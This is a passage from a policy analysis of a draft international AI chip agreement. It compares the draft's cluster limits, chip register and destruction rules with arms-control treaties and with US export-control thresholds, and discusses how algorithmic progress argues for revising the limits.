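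The Washington treaty also banned peacetime preparations for converting merchant ships into warships, except for strengthening their decks to hold guns of up to 6 inches. A chip agreement could similarly restrict civilian hardware by banning gaming cards with the fast connectors that servers use. Players would lose little, and a large group of cards without those connectors would remain a poor substitute for a training cluster.

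### Broken, spare and surplus chips

Article V of the draft treats broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips as working chips until the Coalition Technical Body has had their destruction certified. Owners must destroy them by an approved method under oversight, and the state must submit a destruction certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission.

The rule is strict because an owner can easily say a chip is broken, and this is hard to check. A chip that won't start may only need a new power component. If broken chips didn't count, an owner could report 100 failures, repair the chips and install them at a secret site.

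The CFE treaty is more relaxed. It doesn't count decommissioned equipment awaiting disposal, but each state may exempt only 1 percent of its equipment or 250 items in this way, whichever is greater, and must keep them at no more than eight declared sites. No more than 200 of the items may be tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery. An allowance of 1 percent would be far too generous for chips. In a country with a million H100s, it would leave 10,000 uncounted, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in just over a day.

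But the draft's rule would create a lot of paperwork. If 5 percent of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s failed each year, the operator would need about 14 certificates a day. Certifying a month's failures together would be more practical. Operators also send many failed chips back to the maker for repair, and the draft would require 14 days' notice and approval for each shipment.

A small owner with exactly 16 H100s can go over the limit by replacing a failed chip, because the broken one still counts. The annex could let the owner hand the broken chip to an official, who would seal it and give a receipt. The chip would still count in the national register but not towards the owner's total.

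The Washington treaty divided the scrapping of a warship into two steps. For most of the surplus battleships, navies had six months to make the ship unfit for war by removing guns, ammunition and other equipment, and 18 months to finish the scrapping. Chip owners could follow the same two steps. An inspector would watch a technician drill through the processor on site, and a contractor could shred the remains later in bulk.

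The destruction rules must also define which parts a state has to present for an item to count as destroyed. Under the CFE treaty's protocol on reductions, a state must present the hull, turret and main gun together to get credit for destroying a tank, but it may salvage machine guns below 20 mm. For chips, the essential parts would be the processor and its high-bandwidth memory, since someone could reuse either. The draft's ban on salvage also covers fans, power supplies and metal frames unless the Technical Body permits their reuse. A standing list of harmless parts would reduce waste and spare the Technical Body from answering the same request repeatedly.

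### What the register should contain

All these rules depend on an accurate list of who has what. States would update the draft's register at least every 90 days, whereas INF parties updated their data every six months and CFE parties exchange theirs once a year. The table compares the contents of the draft's register with the data declared under the weapons treaties.

| Information | Does the draft require it? | Nearest rule in a weapons treaty |
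|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | New START: coordinates and site diagrams |
| Type of chip | Yes | START I and New START: lists of existing types |
| Number of chips | Yes | All six treaties limit or list numbers or tonnage |
| Serial number | Where available | New START: unique identifiers |
| Interconnects | Yes | None |
| Condition (in use, spare or broken) | No | START I: deployed and non-deployed missiles |
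| Owner | No | None, because the weapons belong to states |

If the register lists serial numbers only "where available", an owner could swap a working chip whose number is missing or unreadable for a broken one of the same type. Inspectors should attach a tamper-resistant tag to any such chip. The register should also record the owner and the operator of each cluster, since they may be different companies and inspectors will need to question both.

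The entries should add up from one update to the next. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips in January. By April, approved transfers have brought in 800 and taken out 300, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 50. The site should then have 10,450 chips. If inspectors count only 10,430, then 20 are missing, which is enough for a covered cluster somewhere else. The draft already requires all the records needed for this check, but it doesn't explicitly require the check itself.

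Companies will worry about who can read the register, because it would show competitors how much computing power each company has and where. New START kept coordinates, site diagrams and unique identifiers secret unless both sides agreed to release them, but either side could publish national totals. The same rules would suit a chip register. Publishing the totals would let outside researchers compare them with estimates of how many chips manufacturers had sold.

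A register is useful only while states keep reporting to it. Russia suspended its implementation of the CFE treaty in December 2007, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *CFE 2015* (2015) reported that Russian data had been unavailable since. An eight-year gap matters a great deal for tanks, but for chips even one year without data could hide several new data centres. A missed update should therefore lead to an inspection within days.

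### How chips differ from missiles and ships

The largest difference is that there are far more chips to count than weapons. The INF Treaty eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The CFE treaty allowed 40,000 tanks across Europe. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in one quarter of 2026.

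Inspectors could look at every missile in a small arsenal, but they would often have to sample chips. If someone had removed 17 H100s from a site with 100,000, inspectors would have to check the serial numbers of about 16,000 randomly chosen chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing. Sealing whole racks would be easier. If each rack held 72 chips, the site would have about 1,400 racks, and a small team could check every seal.

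Chips are also much smaller than missile silos. START I began counting a silo once its builders had dug the hole and poured the concrete, or a year after digging started if that came first, and satellites could detect that work. One person can carry an AI chip out of a building in a bag, so a count of chips depends much more on records, seals and people willing to report a theft.

Most AI chips belong to companies, which have not signed any treaty and can challenge the rules in court, whereas missiles and warships belonged to the governments that signed the treaties limiting them. As precedents for applying such rules to companies, Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms and the amendments to the Clean Air Act that banned ozone-depleting chemicals. But those laws restricted particular substances, while a chip law would affect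 equipment that companies across the economy use every day.

Counting weapons also gave the parties most of the information they wanted, because a nuclear missile has only one use. The main exception was the space rocket, which can be almost identical to a long-range missile, so START I limited each side to five space launch sites unless both agreed to more. A treaty could not confine the peaceful use of AI to so few sites. A correct count of chips shows how much training a state could do, but inspectors must still find out whether it is doing any.

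Under START I, each warhead attributed to a missile used up part of a national allowance, so both sides had reason to resist high counts. The draft agreement sets no national limit on chips. A high value for a chip only brings more clusters under monitoring, so governments can accept rounding up more easily. The burden falls on private owners whose clusters are near the monitoring threshold, and they should have a quick way to appeal a chip's listed value.

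Finally, chips change much faster than weapons. The Washington treaty normally barred a country from replacing a battleship until 20 years after its completion. START I allowed each side no more than two missile types with a fundamentally new front section while it was in force. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and had followed it with the B200, B300 and Rubin by 2026. A list of chip values would need new entries several times a year, and a limit expressed in H100s would apply to hardware that did not exist when the limit was written.

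## How export controls on computers have moved their thresholds

American officials have been revising export limits on computer hardware since the 1980s. Until the mid-1980s, exporters needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce Department, explains that personal computers made this unworkable because manufacturers around the world were producing them by the million. In January 1985 the department let exporters ship the IBM PC-XT and similar machines freely. Officials then needed a numerical threshold to separate supercomputers from other computers.

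From 1984 the United States and Japan, its main rival producer, jointly controlled exports of a list of the ten or so fastest computers. In June 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS is the unit of Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which, like TPP, adjusts a computer's speed for the length of the numbers it handles.

A licence for a faster machine could require 24-hour surveillance, audits of the computer's activity or limits on who had access to it. These conditions were an early version of a monitored facility, but they were hard to enforce abroad. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the United States had been unable to monitor how buyers in countries such as China used many of the computers it exported.

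### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The later rows of the table show the limits for Tier 3, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The 2000 figure comes from the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), and the January 2001 figure comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

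| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Security safeguards, depending on the country |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Licence for tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licence for tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licence for tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licence for tier 3 |

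The table leaves out two revisions between 1996 and August 2000. From 1991 to 2002, the limit doubled about every 13 months on average, but it rose in jumps. Goodman and colleagues complained that officials put off reviews until industry pressure built up, leaving outdated limits in force.

The last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, rested on weak evidence. The President's report to Congress justified it by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the report listed as makers and found that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server. Defense officials said the prediction came from industry representatives, who also warned that foreign competitors would capture the market if the limit were not raised. The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly.

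Chip makers and cloud companies would put similar pressure on an AI treaty, so any body that revises the treaty's limits should collect its own figures on what is for sale.

### The two-bounds test

Goodman and colleagues wanted a repeatable method for setting the limit. They started from three premises: some important military tasks need powerful computers, some hostile countries can carry out those tasks, and governments can effectively control the computers. The control has no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and it doesn't work if the third is false.

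The premises set a lower and an upper bound on the limit. The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that a hostile country can get, either by making it or by buying a model too widespread to control. How controllable a model is depends on its size, the number sold, the number of makers and sales channels, and how easily an owner can expand it. The upper bound is the least computing power needed for any feared task that requires more than the lower bound. A higher limit would release computers needed for such tasks.

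In mid-1995 the lower bound for a workable limit was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS, because officials had no realistic way of controlling less powerful machines. The limit in force was 1,500. A group of weapons research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would have covered both groups without covering machines that officials couldn't control.

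That gap was closing. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, which would make the computers needed for the easier research tasks impossible to control. They expected it to exceed 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade, well above the minimum needed for military operations. Some harder tasks would still require more powerful computers, but Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses would by then be possible on uncontrollable machines. They recommended updating both bounds at least once a year.

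The export control changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995 drew heavily on the study *Building on the Basics*. The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers, introduced in January 1996, matches the study's upper bound.

Goodman and colleagues also foresaw that the computer industry would undermine the third premise by selling ordinary components that customers could combine into powerful systems. By December 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, other countries could already acquire clusters that exceeded the new limits. The State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively, but a Defense Department analysis from the previous October had concluded that a cluster could not match a single large machine. The argument over training AI models across many small sites also depends on whether smaller linked systems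 can match a single large one.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed on APP the previous December. APP counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, which most physics simulations need. According to the Federal Register, CTP had overstated the scientific ability of cheap processors by up to a factor of two because it also counted operations on shorter numbers.

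To calculate APP, an exporter multiplies a computer's 64-bit rate, in trillions of operations a second, by 0.9 for vector processors (a specialised design common in supercomputers) or by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The new limit was 0.75 WT, which a computer with non-vector processors would reach at 2.5 trillion operations a second. Officials set the limit no lower partly because China already had clusters of ordinary parts among the world's 500 fastest computers.

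Officials had considered simpler and more detailed alternatives, including counting processors and measuring memory or interconnect bandwidth. They found that each was hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

They also had to convert several smaller limits into the new unit. For each one, they found a processor whose CTP was at the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. For example, they used the Intel 386 to convert a limit of 6 MTOPS into 0.00001 WT. Treaty negotiators could use this method if they replaced the H100 as the reference chip.

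Presidents reported further increases above the 0.75 WT limit to Congress in February 2011, March 2012 and June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The first increase carried out a decision that the Wassenaar states had made fourteen months earlier, in December 2009.

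APP would be a poor unit for AI chips because it doesn't count short-number arithmetic, which AI training now depends on. The officials of 2006 left it out because it had little military value. An H100 does about 34 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations a second, so it would score at least 10 WT, more than thirteen times the 2006 limit. The newer B300 has a TPP almost four times as high, but Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed to about 1.3 trillion operations a second, so it would score about 0.4 WT and be uncontrolled.

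### Limits in TPP, 2025 and 2026

The October 2022 controls on AI chips set limits for individual products, and Nvidia's A800 and H800 showed how easily a designer could stay below them. Recent rules also limit how much a buyer or country can obtain in total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, would have done this worldwide. Most countries that were neither close American allies nor under an arms embargo would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A separate exception for small orders would have allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes this exception as covering all but embargoed countries. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more would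 have required advance notice to the government, according to JD Supra.

Small orders did not count towards a country's cap, so thirty buyers in one country could together have imported more than the cap in a year without a licence. The draft agreement's exemption for small clusters has the same weakness.

The diffusion rule never operated. Officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

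In January 2026 the US government began reviewing licences to sell chips like the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change applies to chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB a second of memory bandwidth. Officials seem to have set these ceilings to fit products already on sale. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900.

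The January rule also contains a limit that adjusts automatically. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States, so the limit rises with American sales. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year. By the lower-bound test, the rule allowed sales of chips that China could not easily get elsewhere.

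Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. American officials had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. It followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

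An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s, or 85 Rubin chips. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Sales to American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this second requirement.

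The 12 million TPP may be in one data centre or spread across "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This resembles the draft agreement's test for chips networked to work together and will be just as hard to check from outside. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected providers.

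The table compares these totals with the draft's limit. Times use the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit training and 50 percent utilisation.

| Limit | Total TPP | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement: one unmonitored cluster | 253,184 | 16 | 2 years |
| Diffusion rule: shipment needing notice | 3,200,000 | 202 | 58 days |
| November 2026 rule: remote access | 12,000,000 | 758 | 15 days |
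| Diffusion rule: small orders, per buyer each year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 7 days |
| Diffusion rule: country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 6 hours |

TPP measures speed, so none of these limits restricts how long a customer can compute. A company that rented 750 H100s for a year could perform about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than seven times the estimated total for training DeepSeek's V3. That gap can be acceptable in an export rule meant to slow a competitor, but it would defeat a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

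### The two bounds under a treaty

For the draft agreement's threshold, the lower bound is the size below which authorities can't find or track a cluster. Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become quite difficult to find below 100 H100-equivalents. The upper bound is the smallest cluster that could complete a banned run in a time that matters, which they put at about 16 H100-equivalents. Because the upper bound is below the lower one, no workable threshold exists on a strict reading of the test.

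That reading is too strict for most owners. The 1995 study was about whether the United States could keep computers away from governments that wanted them. Under a treaty, a chip owner's own government has promised to register the chips, so it can use sales records, inspections and the courts. Data-centre chips also do well on several of the study's measures of controllability, since they come from a few designers and even fewer factories. Gaming cards do badly because shops sell them in huge numbers, which is another reason to treat them separately. The test still gives serious reason to worry about a government that decides to cheat, because the treaty then has to work against the owner's government too.

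Export limits could rise because the United States mainly wanted to stay ahead, and an old supercomputer mattered less once everyone had faster ones. A treaty against superintelligence has to prevent it from being built, and building it takes less hardware as algorithms improve, so the treaty's limits would have to fall. At the drafters' rate of a threefold algorithmic gain each year, five or six H100s could do after one year what had taken sixteen.

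Goodman and colleagues had noticed the same effect in military computing, where better software reduced the computing power needed for a given task. Their answer was to drop a task from the list once a country could do it cheaply on computers that export controls couldn't restrict. The drafters can't do that, because training a superintelligence is the one task the agreement exists to prevent. They can only lower the limit, slow algorithmic progress or find better ways to detect small clusters.

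Chip controls since 2022 show that governments can tighten hardware rules, though American policy has also reversed within months. Tighter rules usually affect future sales and leave delivered machines in place. The November 2026 rule goes further, requiring data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold to get a licence within 90 days. Lowering a treaty's limit would go further still, because people who had bought their clusters lawfully would have to declare them and perhaps move them off their own premises.

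## Revising the limits as chips and algorithms improve

Improvements in chips and algorithms push the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents in opposite directions. Faster chips take ordinary machines over the limit, so their owners will want it raised. Better algorithms let clusters below the limit train more capable models, so the limit has to fall to give the same protection.

### Faster chips under a fixed limit

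A standard eight-chip H100 server has 8 H100-equivalents. An eight-chip B200 server has about 18, so a customer who replaces one H100 server with one B200 server goes from half the limit to above it. Eight Rubin chips have about 71.

A single chip may soon exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The highest TPP of Nvidia's best data-centre chip grew 8.8-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a single chip would exceed the limit in 2027. The 16-bit rate only quadrupled over the same period, and at that pace a single chip would reach the limit around 2030.

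Gaming cards are much further below the limit. Between the RTX 3090 of 2020 and the RTX 5090 of early 2025, TPP rose by about 28 percent a year. If that continued, a gaming card would reach one H100-equivalent in 2028 and sixteen around 2039. These dates are rough, since each trend is based on two products. Article VIII is also meant to delay them by restricting the design of faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues add that the restriction could extend to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if that hardware threatened verification.

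Raising the limit to keep one standard server exempt would be a mistake, because an unmonitored cluster of 71 H100-equivalents could reach the Strict Threshold in under six months instead of two years. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this by keeping the permitted computing power the same, so the number of chips allowed falls as chips improve.

However, that computing power gets cheaper. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the factor at 1.5. At those rates, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost $50,000 six to nine years later. This would weaken the drafters' point that very few individuals own so much, and a state could equip more hidden sites for the same money.

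Growth inside monitored facilities matters too, because a state could seize its own declared chips and start a banned run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the stock of chips doubles every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a rival that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, so the rival would have less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can remain worth keeping for both countries for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both figures are only illustrative because they depend on assumed payoffs and costs. Article VI of the draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production, which would slow the growth of the stock, but both members would have to agree.

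### How quickly an equally protective limit falls

Suppose the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. A cluster that takes two years to train that model can then be smaller by the same factor:

equally protective limit after t years = 16 ÷ r^t

If the limit fell threefold each year, it would be 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. It would drop below a single H100 after about two and a half years. If it fell sixtyfold each year, it would reach that point in eight months.

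| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit reaches 8 H100s after | Limit reaches one H100 after | Limit reaches one RTX 5090 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 4 years | 5.2 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 8 months | 11 months |

Faster gaming cards would bring the last date forward. If each year the cards continued to improve by 28 percent and algorithms improved threefold, the best card would reach the falling limit after about 2.7 years.

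The training limits would also have to fall. As Barnett points out, better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on monitored clusters without exceeding the permitted FLOP. The largest run allowed without approval would be 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of that size could after 4.2 years match a model that took 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began, or after two years if they became ten times as efficient each year.

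### Where the range of 3 to 60 comes from

Barnett cites estimates that algorithms become threefold to sixtyfold more efficient each year. The low figure, which the drafters use, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The study covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach models to follow instructions or reason at length. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Ho gives the study's 95 percent interval, with updated data, as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

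*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year. It found that the price of running frontier models to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, it looked only at open models, because competition affects their prices less, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The cost of training models could fall at a different rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these results alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

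The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least computing any developer had used to reach each score on an index of ten benchmarks. The computing needed fell 57-fold per year by a weighted average of the trends and 16-fold by the median. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

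One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the reader's own forecast was fairly close to Scher's estimate, implying a thirteenfold fall in the year to September 2026.

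Other estimates lie between the two ends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models on a common scale of ability, and its main method gave about sixfold. As a check, the paper also looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing, and this gave a central figure of tenfold, with a range from 2 to 400. In February 2026 Ho's best guess was tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The threefold figure in the draft is therefore near the bottom of the recent estimates.

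The highest estimates probably exaggerate the danger from a secret attempt at superintelligence. Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little computing power developers need to match an existing ability. Catching up is easier partly because developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Someone trying to go beyond every existing model has no stronger model to learn from. Catch-up is the right measure for the danger that small groups could use little computing power to copy a model that was already dangerous when the agreement began.

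Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on the growth of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Much of the measured progress could therefore come from a few old ideas that helped more as training runs grew. If so, a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would slow measured progress. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result relies on extrapolating the trend across a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

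A limit on cluster size doesn't by itself keep a secret training run too small to benefit from those gains. Sixteen H100s running for two years reach 10^24 FLOP, which is beyond the scale to which the paper extended its trend.

Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement may have come from cleaner, more targeted and artificially generated training data, and it isn't clear how much of that gain depends on scale.

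### AI systems that speed up AI research

All these estimates describe periods when people did most of the research. If AI systems do more of it, progress could speed up, even under an agreement that freezes the number of chips.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two conditions that must hold for software progress to keep accelerating with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. AI has to take over new kinds of research task quickly enough that the tasks still needing people don't become the bottleneck. Each chip also has to do more research as the software improves, because the same chips have to cover ever more tasks.

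Data on recent progress suggested that the first condition probably holds and the second is borderline. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but that share depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, which is disputed. It was 0 percent in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

The model leaves out the computing that researchers need for training and experiments, which the draft agreement would restrict. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of computing to develop and prove. Small improvements need much less. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s. The draft would let anyone keep twice that much hardware unmonitored.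 Gundlach, who analysed the contest in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, warns that it misses gains that appear only at larger scale.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the same contest to compare AI agents with people. Each further 1 percent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on AI agents, METR estimated that people were better value than agents above a budget threshold somewhere between $0 and $3,000. These runs were preliminary and took place in July 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

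Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests a larger effect, although it concerns programming rather than the discovery of better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to the coding tool Codex completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

### Restricting the research

To keep the limit from shrinking, Article VIII would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body would classify each kind of research as prohibited or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled kind. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

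Scher and colleagues worry about single discoveries that can arrive with little warning, as well as the steady threefold trend. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might not need many chips.

The agreement may have to last for decades, so even a fairly successful ban would leave some need to revise the limit. If the ban held progress to 20 percent a year, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents after just under four years and to one H100-equivalent after about 15 years.

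To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Barnett agrees that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research.

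Restrictions on publishing mathematics and computer code would also face free-speech challenges. The drafters' main American precedent is the rule that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it, but no court has clearly ruled on whether that rule violates free speech. The restrictions would affect many more people than nuclear secrecy does.

Data work would be particularly hard to police. If better data explains much of past progress, inspectors would have to watch both the scientists who design algorithms and the companies that write exercises and label examples for AI training. The draft's definition of AI methods covers data curation and generation, but the same staff could be preparing data for a permitted medical model.

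The most serious objection is that AI systems may do the research. Interviews and employment records wouldn't help detect work that existing models carry out on an exempt cluster. Barnett concludes that restrictions aimed at people would then be far less effective. A ban agreed before AI systems can do the research could still slow progress considerably, because it would end most open publication and commercial funding. It would be least effective against a secret state programme, and the other parties wouldn't know about that programme's discoveries when they set the limit.

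### A disputed tightening lapses after thirty days

Article III lets the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body change the cluster limit immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days, and keeping it in place after that requires a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first means both the United States and China.

Suppose the Director-General cuts the limit from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents on 1 March because a new training method has leaked. China supports the cut, but the United States thinks the evidence is weak. The limit returns to 16 on 31 March, even if the method works as the Director-General feared.

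The draft's 120-day deadline for gathering clusters runs only from the agreement's entry into force. The draft sets no deadline for clusters that a later change to the limits brings in, so their owners could wait to see whether the change survived. Few owners would have moved any chips by then, because moving them also requires 14 days' notice and approval.

Each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a veto could end an emergency change before the thirty days are over. The draft also does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on day 31. The number 16 also appears in Article II, which is not on the lists of articles whose details the Technical Body may revise. Moving the number to an annex would avoid an argument over whether changing it requires a formal amendment.

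Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it makes the agreement resistant to pressure to relax its limits. The rule does prevent one member from openly raising the limit. But when algorithms improve, leaving the limit unchanged has the same effect as raising it, and any one member can keep it unchanged by withholding consent.

### Other ways to revise the limit

**Automatic indexing.** The agreement could lower the limit by a fixed proportion each year unless both Council members agreed to stop, so a single member could no longer block a tightening. The rate would be hard to choose. Cutting the limit threefold each year would be too slow if progress were tenfold a year. If the research ban worked, the same cut would bring gaming PCs under monitoring within about three years for no benefit. Negotiators could tie the cut to measured progress instead, but the existing measurements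 depend on competing companies releasing new models, which the agreement would largely end.

Article XIV provides for a review conference after three years and every three years after that. By the first conference, the limit needed for the same protection would have fallen by a factor of 27 if progress were threefold a year, or 1,000 if it were tenfold. The drafters accept that the interval may need to be shorter. Annual reviews, which Goodman and colleagues recommended for export controls, would reduce the gap to a factor of three or ten. A conference also can't change the limit, because that power stays with the Council.

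Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models that developers train within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change. If a new model trained with 10^23 FLOP did as well as one trained with 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began, efficiency would have risen tenfold, and the limit could fall accordingly. These tests measure efficiency gains directly, and they can also detect new prompting methods that make an old model more capable without further training.

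However, the tests would show little of what a cheat could achieve with a forbidden technique, because runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the approved list. The Technical Body could get better evidence by trying suspicious new methods on its own monitored cluster, but its staff would then be doing the research that the agreement prohibits, and their results would need strict protection.

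Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments. The convention's Executive Council has 90 days to recommend for or against a proposed change. If it recommends approval and no state objects within another 90 days, the change passes, and it normally takes effect 180 days later. If a state objects, the conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus.

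A chip treaty could usefully copy the rule that silence counts as consent, so that a change can't fail merely because a government is slow to respond. The timetable is too slow for chips, since even an undisputed change can take about a year. The two-thirds vote would be harder to copy. In a council of two, it would require both members to agree, and in a larger conference, neither the United States nor China is likely to let smaller states outvote it on its own data centres.

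A better rule for the draft would reverse what happens when the Council disagrees. The Director-General could cut the limit by no more than half at a time, and the cut would stand unless both members voted to cancel it. The Technical Body would have to share its test results with the parties, and a second cut would require new evidence. The drafters warn of overzealous officials imposing pointless restrictions, and they have reason to worry, since this rule would give the Director-General considerable power over American and Chinese companies. Both governments would still choose the Director-General together and could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

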